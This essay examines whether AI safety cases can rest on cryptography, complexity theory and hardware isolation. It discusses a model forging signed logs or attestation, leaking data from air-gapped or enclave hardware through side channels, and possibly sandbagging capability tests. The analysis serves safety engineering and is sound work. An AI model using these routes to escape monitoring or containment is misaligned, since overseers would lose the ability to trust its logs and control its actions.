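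In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Such a computer could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family of public-key methods with shorter keys. Nobody had built one, but NIST, the standards bureau's successor, began choosing "post-quantum" replacements that rely on other mathematical problems. One candidate, SIKE, used an idea that cryptographers had studied for eleven years. It was still under consideration in 2022 when two Belgian researchers recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST's main choices, published in 2024, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

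### The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies, including the NSA and the White House cyber office, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In their joint statement, which the NSA published, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

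The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", so a software patch could not fix them. The companies had told the US government promptly. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

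They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and will finish the critical systems sooner.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery after the NSA briefed it through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat, expected any exploitation to come from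 national security agencies rather than criminals, and kept Britain's 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

The news was mixed up with a different result. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Structured lattices underlie the main post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported research and said it was still confident in those standards. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. The explicit public assurance that the secret findings do not affect the new standards therefore comes from the companies that made those findings. The NSA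 supports it indirectly by continuing to direct everyone to those standards in its guidance.

Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are affected. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA wants operators to find and list systems that use these curves, but still permits larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. Hurst is less confident about what the permitted algorithms reveal, since the agency's earlier guidance had already specified those larger sizes.

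The behaviour of browser makers adds some weight to Valsorda's reading. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, the most common such curve, but keep trusting those that use 2,048-bit RSA. P-256 is usually considered the stronger of the two, since breaking it should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as breaking 3,072-bit RSA. Soghoian also relays Schneier's report that a reliable source calls P-256 broken. Cryptographers, though, call a code broken once any attack needs much less computation than its designers claimed, even if the attack is still impractical.

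### When the system under assessment is good at mathematics

AI safety cases can rely on cryptography in several ways. A developer may argue that nobody can use a stolen copy of the weights because it is encrypted. She may argue that the record of what a model did is accurate because a digital signature on each entry would expose any change. Or she may use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, to show that only approved software is running. All three arguments assume that breaking a code or forging a signature takes more computing power than anyone has.

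The December findings weaken that reasoning most where the model is itself the possible attacker. The evidence for a hardness assumption is that able people have tried for decades and failed. That is weaker evidence about a system that has just found what those people missed than about attackers who search as people do. The two companies' models were unreleased, so the first systems able to find such a weakness may be running inside a developer's own data centre, with a large supply of computing power and next to the keys and logs in question.

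It helps to test whether a model can break a given code, as Anthropic and OpenAI do before release. But a failed attempt is good evidence that the model can't break the code only if it tried its best, and red teams face the same difficulty with any hidden ability. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are sensible, but they make the argument partly circular. If a code is safe only because models decline to attack it, a safety case that uses the code to contain a model still depends on the model's behaviour.

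Some types of cryptography are more exposed than others. Developers usually encrypt stored weights with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the data. AES does not depend on factoring or elliptic curves, and nothing public suggests that the new findings affect it. Weights are more likely to be exposed through the public-key methods that machines use to send each other the AES key, or through hardware that leaks it. Signed logs and attestation depend directly on public-key signatures. A model that could forge these signatures could rewrite its own logs or make an altered system look approved, and signature checks would not detect the change.

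### Long testing and timely replacement

Cryptographers can fairly reply that surviving decades of public attack is evidence of a code's strength. The key used in DES, for example, was too short, but after two decades of study the best mathematical attack still needed about 2⁴³ known blocks of text encrypted under one key, so trying every key was simpler in practice. The 2026 findings also fit this view. Valsorda argues that the laboratories are evidently examining the lattice standards, and that the best they have found is a purely theoretical result. A code that strong models have seriously tried and failed to break has passed a harder test than any code had before.

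However, outsiders can only count the attacks they hear about. IBM's designers knew of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, strengthened DES against it and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until 1990. Something similar may be happening with AI. According to a Reuters report of 6 December that Soghoian summarises, the NSA has halted the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and has proposed that any further work require security clearances and that the agency see the results first. Such rules might keep attacks from people who would misuse them, but they would make the absence of published attacks much weaker evidence of safety.

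The other reply is that people can replace a weakened standard before anyone exploits it. Replacements for this one exist, and Whitehouse says about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Engineers can also combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, which helps as long as the two do not share a weakness. Replacement can be slow, though. NIST began seeking a successor to DES in 1997, published AES in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the $250,000 machine. Under an executive order of June 2026, US agencies have until 2035 to complete the present change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

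How much it helps to replace a weakened code depends on what the code was protecting. A developer can re-sign old logs with a new method if she does so before anyone can forge the old signatures, but she cannot re-encrypt a copy of the weights that a thief has already taken. If the thief also recorded the exchange that carried the key, and that exchange used a weakened method, the weights stay secret only until somebody can break that method. That might be acceptable if the model will be obsolete by then, but the developer has to state in the safety case how long the weights must stay secret.

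Attestation is harder still to update, because the signing key sits in a chip. Garrett writes that most trusted platform modules, the security chips that hold a device's identity key, support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 if they are more than a couple of years old. He reasons that a weak key inside a chip might still be the better choice if breaking P-256 costs more than extracting the key from the hardware, which he estimates at tens of thousands of dollars at most. He cannot tell whether breaking P-256 costs more, because nobody has published the cost of the new attack. Without that figure, a developer whose attestation depends on P-256 cannot calculate a margin.

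## Problems with no efficient general solution

Nobody has proved that any code with short keys is hard to break, but computer scientists have proved many results about the difficulty of other problems. Two opposite arguments about AI use these results. One is that an AI could not design something dangerous because the necessary calculations are intractable. The other is that no developer could ever show an AI to be safe because checking it is intractable. The theorems behind both arguments are about the worst case over all possible inputs, whereas a safety case is about particular inputs.

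### Undecidable and NP-hard problems

In this field, a problem is a general question with many instances. For example, "Does this program ever stop?" is a problem, and each program is an instance of it. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm correctly answers every instance in finite time.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption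 that H is always correct. The proof needs no unproved assumption, so undecidability is a hard limit.

People can still prove whether particular programs stop. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a very simple kind of machine with n states can take before stopping, and no algorithm can compute it for every n. But Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870. They listed 181,385,789 five-state machines and determined whether each one stops.

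NP-hardness concerns how much computation a problem requires. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the idea with a difficult Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class that it can quickly solve. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³.

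The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. 3-SAT is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Since it also belongs to NP, it is *NP-complete*.

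Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026, so NP-hardness shows difficulty only under a hardness assumption. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put the chance that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that the worst cases of 3-SAT take at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. He raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP on 23 November. The refutation means that 3-SAT is easier than the hypothesis allowed, but it may still be hard. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P equals NP might not help in practice, because the resulting method could still be too slow to use.

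A proof that P and NP differ would make NP-hardness a proven limit, but only on the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved which route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was shortest.

### The argument from intractable simulation

Some people with experience of computational physics use intractability to argue against scenarios in which an AI designs a dangerous technology purely by calculation and gets it right the first time. Their argument has five steps:

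1. An AI has limited time and computing power, and less of both if it has to hide what it is doing.
2. Exact simulation of matter needs far more than that.
3. The AI therefore has to approximate, and approximations contain errors.
4. A dangerous design would need more accurate predictions than the approximations can give.
5. So the AI has to test its designs in a laboratory, which takes time, produces mistakes and may attract attention.

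The second step rests on the size of an exact description of N electrons, which needs a number for every combination of their positions. If a grid allows K values for each of an electron's three coordinates, the description needs K³ᴺ numbers. With 28 electrons and ten values per coordinate, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists get round this with approximations whose computing time grows much more slowly, typically as N³ for a fast method and N⁴ for a more accurate one. But if the faster method takes one minute for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 10,000, and the more accurate method could take 19,000 years. For some simple crystals, the more accurate method still gives basic electrical properties with errors of several per cent.

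The first three steps are sound, but the fourth mistakenly treats 10⁸⁴, which is what one way of describing the electrons requires, as evidence about R, the least that the harm requires by any method. Nobody has shown that a dangerous design needs anything like an exact simulation. Engineers design bridges without simulating every atom. They choose designs whose behaviour they can predict and make the beams thicker than their calculations require. Someone designing a weapon can do the same, because she needs only one design that works and can avoid those she cannot analyse.

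Defenders of the argument reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that an AI could carry out a plan, and that this person should show that each step is computable. That is a reasonable demand in a debate about how likely a disaster is. In a safety case, however, the developer has to show that the plan is infeasible, and a list of steps that look difficult does not show that.

### Protein folding

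Protein folding is a good test of this reasoning because people had strong grounds for thinking it intractable. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a characteristic shape, and the problem is to predict the shape from the order of the units. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the number of possible shapes is enormous. A chain of 100 units has 198 angles that can turn. If each has three stable positions, the chain has 3¹⁹⁸ possible shapes, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴. A computer that tested a trillion shapes per second would need about 10⁷⁵ years to test them all.

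Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so they cannot be going through every possible shape. Levinthal's count measures the work a blind search would take, much like the energy needed to try every 256-bit key.

The theorems came later and seem stronger. *A replica exchange Monte Carlo algorithm for protein folding* notes that finding the best shape is NP-hard even in simplified models that confine the chain to a grid. *Protein folding in HP model on hexagonal lattices with diagonals* describes a popular model with only two kinds of bead, in which the best shape has the most contacts between beads of one kind. Fast approximate methods exist for this model, but their guarantees are weak. On a square grid, the first method guaranteed a quarter of the maximum number of contacts, and a later one guaranteed a third.

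In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind contest to predict proteins' structures from their sequences before the laboratory measurements are published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because AlphaFold 2 comes with no guarantee for arbitrary chains, and somebody could probably construct chains whose structures it would get wrong. But it does well on the proteins that organisms use, which evolution has selected partly because they fold reliably. A safety case written in 2018 on the premise that nobody could predict protein structures would have failed two years later, even though the theorems it cited were correct.

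Even approximate solutions can be NP-hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method's approximation is NP-hard. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88 per cent of the maximum number of such links, and guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. But these are worst-case results too, and a method with no guarantee may still do better on the networks that people use in practice.

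Defenders of the simulation argument can fairly object that protein folding was a favourable case. Predicting a shape is easier than predicting how a new device will interact with everything around it, and some properties of matter depend on electron behaviour that has resisted approximation for decades. The defenders may be right about any particular property, but their evidence is the record of failed approximations, which supports only a contingent estimate. The size of the search space does not help to tell which problems will stay difficult, because it was astronomical for protein folding as well.

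### What has to be measured

The simulation argument's conclusion is that an AI would need laboratory work. A better reason to believe this is that some of the necessary facts may be missing. For example, an AI can't calculate the electrical properties of a particular lump of silicon unless somebody has measured its impurities.

Suppose an AI has to guess an employee's ten-character password from a week of conversation with her. If she chose each character at random from the lowercase letters and digits, there are 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and the conversation contains no information about which is right. The AI's first guess then has one chance in 3.7 quadrillion of being correct, however much computing power it has. This is a hard limit like the one Shannon proved for the one-time pad, and it depends on similar conditions. The conversation may help a great deal if the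 password is her cat's name and a year, and the AI may not need to guess at all if it can get into the computer that checks the password.

AlphaFold 2 also depended on measurement. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Because these structures were already public, the program could use them to predict new ones without new laboratory work. A developer who argues that her model would need experiments therefore has to show that published data don't already make them unnecessary. If she can, controls on laboratory access become useful evidence. Her argument then depends on an inventory of what people know, which changes with every publication, rather than on complexity theory.

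### The halting problem as an argument against containment

Intractability can also be used to argue against the developer. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from the halting problem that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper calls a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a program, Harm(R, D), that determines whether program R would harm anyone when given input D.

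The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step, so it causes harm exactly when T stops on I. A working version of Harm could therefore determine whether T stops by checking whether HaltHarm causes harm. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

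So far the theorem covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They consider allowing only a restricted class of programs that people can verify, but reject this because they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

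The proof is correct, but it depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which the control strategy must stop every harmful program and permit every harmless one. The impossibility disappears if a developer gives up the second requirement. She can then use a checker that approves a program only after finding a proof that it is safe. The checker will reject many harmless programs, perhaps nearly all the useful ones, but rejecting every harmful one is consistent with the theorem.

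A time limit also makes the halting problem decidable, since one can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Even without a time limit, the problem is decidable in principle for a real computer, because its memory is finite and it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In practice, the check could take far too long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. The obstacle for real machines is therefore the amount of computation required, which the halting theorem does not address.

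Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They note that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee that no app will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Still, a safety case needs only a low enough risk, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million a year, and the theorem rules out only a guarantee of zero risk. The title of the Max Planck Society's public announcement of the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond this result.

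To show how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues compared it to identifying busy beavers, and noted that about 40 five-state machines had resisted every attempt to show that they run forever. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all of these cases. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that larger machines need ever more complicated methods, but no one could have used the theorem to predict where progress would stop.

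### Checking one's own rules

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers an AI that checks for itself whether it has understood its rules, and proves that a simplified version of this task is NP-complete. In the simplified version, the rules contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. The task is to decide whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

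In Young's example, an AI must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Young adds two constraints. An AI that does what users ask must record conversations, and one that corrects mistakes must serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

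The proof translates 3-SAT into this form. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, true and false become its two meanings, and each condition becomes a constraint. A fast way to check any set of rules would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Young infers that if an AI responds quickly to a complicated question about its rules, it "cannot possibly be performing complete verification".

That inference is too strong, because NP-hardness sets no minimum time for an instance of a given size. Thirty ambiguous terms have about a billion combinations, and an ordinary computer can go through them all in minutes. The three-term example is also an easy kind of problem, because each constraint links only two terms. A computer can quickly solve even a very long list of such constraints, and the difficulty begins only when constraints link three or more terms. Once someone has written down the AI's reading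 of its rules, a computer can also check it easily by going through the constraints one by one.

The theorem also concerns whether a consistent reading exists, but a developer wants to know whether the AI has adopted the reading she intended. Young recognises this gap and proposes the further problem of determining whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, which Young conjectures is harder still.

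Young answers the objection that typical cases may be easy by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers will look for it. This is a good reply when attackers choose the instance, as they do when they write prompts to get around a model's rules. But in Young's formal problem, the instance is the set of rules, which the developer writes. Young recommends writing separate rules that overlap as little as possible, so that a system can work through them in order without a large search. This is sensible, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for well-chosen rules.

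Young also cites the result as a reason to prefer physically enforced bounds, but it supports them only modestly. A better reason is that any definition of "harm" is incomplete, and no amount of computing power would fix that.

### Programs that people can check

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues within two months. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that developers are interested in particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians can easily prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can write programs to be easy to verify, and could build even a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

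Some programs have been proved to meet their specifications. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for the core of an operating system called seL4, which is about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumed that the hardware works correctly, and it took years of effort even though the program is tiny by commercial standards.

Large neural networks are not yet programs of this kind. Young cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even a common simple type of network is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so each can be on or off, and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. As with proteins, the networks people use may still be verifiable despite the theorem, and Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But those networks had 300 units each, and their specification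 concerned the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody has a comparable specification for a conversation or a piece of research.

Developers have also moved away from the design that CSER recommends. A language model with a limit on how much text it can produce always stops, so its halting problem is trivial. Current AI agents, however, routinely write and run programs. Developers can restrict how long those programs run and what they can access, but they have given up the easiest way to avoid Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

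### What the theorems license

Because of undecidability, a reviewer can reject outright any claim that a monitor will stop every harmful program and permit every harmless one. Undecidability is not a reason to reject a safety case for a particular program that runs for a limited time under a checker that refuses whatever it cannot verify. NP-hardness is a reason to ask how large an instance a checking tool can handle and who chooses the instances, since an attacker who wants to evade the tool will look for the hardest ones. Worst-case hardness does not stop an attacker who wants to design something, because she will look for the easiest instances.

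An inability argument requires a lower bound on the computation that any method would need to perform the particular task at its actual size. Neither undecidability nor NP-hardness provides that bound.

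## Hardware isolation and side channels

A developer who cannot prove that a harmful task is hard can try to keep the model away from everything it would need to do the task. She can run the model on an isolated machine and argue that the machine offers no path out, however capable the model is. Companies use the same reasoning to protect keys and model weights. The cap in such an argument is zero bits, so nobody has to estimate the requirement closely. The argument then depends entirely on the third premise, that the description of the system leaves out no other route.

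Ordinary computers already depend on isolation. Many programs share one memory, and the processor checks every access against a table of which program may read or write which part. Ordinary programs may not touch the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Cloud companies use similar checks to keep customers apart on a shared machine. These rules cover instructions, addresses and values, but a computer also takes time, draws power, gets warm and emits radio waves. In 1960 British intelligence found the unencrypted text of French embassy telexes leaking faintly onto the cable that carried the encrypted version. Engineers have kept finding leaks of this kind, called side channels, ever since.

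### Screens, timing and power

Military specialists knew by the 1960s that computers leak data by radio, but they kept their countermeasures secret. In 1985 Wim van Eck, in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, showed that an eavesdropper could often pick up a screen's picture with an ordinary black-and-white television. Civilians had assumed that this took professionals with very sophisticated equipment. The screens of the time amplified their picture signal to several hundred volts, and their stray emissions closely resembled a television broadcast. An add-on costing about $15 steadied the picture.

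Van Eck got a clear image from screens in plastic cases at about 50 metres and from those in metal cases at about 10 metres. He estimated that a better aerial and a better choice of frequency would extend these distances to about a kilometre and 200 metres. Every screen he tested met the proposed limits on radio interference. The Dutch post and telephone company, where he worked, had already received complaints from people whose televisions were accidentally showing a nearby travel agency's data. Full shielding could double or triple the price of a screen, so van Eck proposed a cheaper fix, a $20 circuit that drew the lines of the picture in a secret order.

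The next side channel was timing. In 1996 Paul Kocher pointed out in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that decryption takes time, and that the time can depend on the key. Mathematicians who analysed codes such as RSA had treated decryption as a single step from input to output. A simple RSA program works through the private key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1, so someone who accurately times many decryptions can work out the key without factoring anything. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh at Stanford University used timing to recover a web server's private key across a local network, with about a million queries. Programmers now disguise each input with a random number before decrypting it, or write the code so that its running time does not depend on the key.

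In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that a device's power consumption can reveal its secret key. Smart cards, such as bank cards with a chip, hold a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. The card's designers assumed that an outsider sees only its inputs and outputs, but whoever owns the card reader also supplies the card's power and can measure how much it draws. In one example they published, power recordings of 1,000 encryptions were enough to tell a correct guess about part of a DES key from wrong ones.

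Power analysis was so damaging because it lets an attacker test small pieces of a key separately. A search for a whole 56-bit DES key has to try up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys, because the attacker can't tell when a wrong key is almost right. Power use, however, depends on small pieces of the key. DES has eight six-bit pieces, which take at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, and the remaining eight bits take at most 256 more. A longer key adds little protection, since each extra piece adds to the number of guesses instead of multiplying it. Designers responded by mixing random values into the calculation and by changing keys before an attacker can collect enough recordings. Electrical noise alone is a weaker defence, because an attacker can remove it by averaging over more recordings.

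### Memory that changes its neighbours

Side channels leak information, whereas Rowhammer, which Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues described in 2014, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row often and quickly enough can disturb the charge in the rows beside it and flip their bits, though programmers had assumed that reading a row leaves the others unchanged. Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every one made in 2012 and 2013, and as few as 139,000 accesses were enough to flip a bit. In 2015, researchers at Google showed that a program without special privileges could use the effect to take over a computer.

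Manufacturers addressed Rowhammer by having the chip refresh the rows next to any that a program reads heavily. Researchers got past this protection in DDR4 memory in 2020. In 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google did the same in DDR5, the current generation, on all 15 modules they tested from one large manufacturer. The underlying weakness had also grown, because smaller cells sit closer together and hold less charge. By 2020, some chips needed fewer than 10,000 accesses to flip a bit in a neighboring row. The number of accesses a chip can tolerate is a contingent estimate, and it has steadily fallen as manufacturing has advanced.

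### Spectre and Meltdown

Fast processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them before slow steps, such as fetching a value from memory, have finished. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues with the correct instructions. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues write that designers had "previously assumed" that such errors did not have "any security implications".

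Discarding the results does not remove data that the abandoned instructions may have fetched into the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read much faster than main memory. A program can time its own reads to find out what is in the cache, and so learn something about data it was not allowed to see. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) used this technique to read the kernel's memory from an ordinary program at up to 503 kilobytes per second. At that rate, reading 16 gigabytes would take about nine hours, and reading a 256-bit key would take a small fraction of a second. The flaw affected Intel processors going back to at least 2010.

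The processors were working as designed. Lipp and colleagues point out that the problem arises only in the hardware, not in the abstract definition of how the processor should compute. Even a program with a mathematical proof of correctness, like the seL4 kernel, would have leaked data, because its proof used the abstract definition.

An existing patch called KAISER, written to stop a different leak, partly protects operating systems against Meltdown. It removes most of the kernel's memory from the page table that an ordinary program uses, leaving little for an attacker to read. KAISER does not stop Spectre, in which the attacker tricks another program into leaking its own memory. Kocher and colleagues found that Intel, AMD and ARM processors used in billions of devices were vulnerable to Spectre, and concluded that a sound repair would need new processor designs and a shared understanding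 of what a chip is permitted to leak.

KAISER also relied on the assumption that a program cannot reach memory missing from its page table. According to *Fallout* (2019), an attack called Foreshadow showed within months that it sometimes can. Intel then sold processors that resisted Meltdown, but these were more vulnerable than older ones to a related leak described in *Fallout*.

### Computers with no network

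An air-gapped computer has no network connection. Armies, power companies and some banks use such computers for their most sensitive work, on the assumption that data cannot leave them. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have tested that assumption for more than a decade. In 2014 they used radio waves from an isolated computer's screen cable to send data to a mobile phone up to about seven metres away. The data moved at 13 to 60 bytes per second, and even the slower rate would carry a 256-bit key in under three seconds. In 2015 they passed data between two computers 40 centimetres apart using only heat, at eight bits an hour.

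In a covert channel, a program deliberately sends data by a means not intended for communication. The defenses are mostly physical. Operators ban phones from the room, remove loudspeakers, keep isolated machines well away from connected ones and shield the walls.

The attacks in this research require malicious software on the isolated computer. Getting it there is difficult but possible. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached isolated machines in an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. The usual objection is that this difficulty makes the attacks unlikely, and for most users it is a good objection. But it doesn't apply to a developer who uses an air gap to contain a model she does not trust, because the untrusted program is on the machine from the start. She can still argue that nobody outside is receiving what the model transmits.

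### TEE.fail

The newest kind of isolation tries to protect data from the owner of the machine. A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a processor, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models among the uses of these environments. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which treats the cloud company's own management software as untrusted. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with a key that this software never receives. It also provides attestation, which lets a remote customer check what software the protected area started with before sending any secrets.

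*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack that uses a device placed between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. The attack works without breaking the cipher because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the key and, with control of the operating system, can make revealing values appear. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that the server version could protect up to a terabyte.

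The researchers' findings differed between the three manufacturers:

- On fully updated Intel machines they recovered attestation keys. With such a key they could sign a statement that any software was running under protection when it was not.
- On AMD's latest processors they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the management software, but it does not hide the wires.
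- They did not extract a key from Nvidia's graphics processors. Nvidia's attestation relies on the main processor's protected area, however, and once that was broken they could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. AI workloads then passed the check while running with no protection at all.

Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Several companies had defended their use of these processors by arguing that physical attacks need an expensive laboratory, much as people before van Eck believed that eavesdropping needed professional equipment. The price of a known attack is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs to spend, since it shows what one team paid, but those companies had treated it as a lower limit.

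The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel repeats its earlier statement to the same effect in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier responds in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

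Manufacturers had always excluded physical attacks in their documents, and Asad and colleagues argue that the attack confirms they were right to do so. But they also note that the exclusion puts customers in an odd position. The cloud company usually owns the building and runs the management software, so customers must assume its software is hostile while trusting it not to open the case. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so a customer cannot tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage. A developer who cites attestation in a safety case therefore has to show separately that nobody hostile can get physical access to the machine.

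### Responses in 2026

No software update can repair the encryption, because it is built into the chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, partly because the slowness of the stronger encryption helped end Intel's earlier design. The main response has been to prove who manages the machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a customer checks that the identifier matches the one in the attestation. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar certificate of ownership for its processors. Rezabek and colleagues instead tie the attestation to a second security chip that the cloud provider certifies.

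These schemes help a customer who trusts a large cloud company but fears an impostor, by replacing a claim about hardware with a claim about people. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that a provider has more to lose in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, including through the supply chain. The certificates therefore give little assurance when the operator itself is under suspicion, for example when an inspector wants to know what an AI developer is running in its own data centre.

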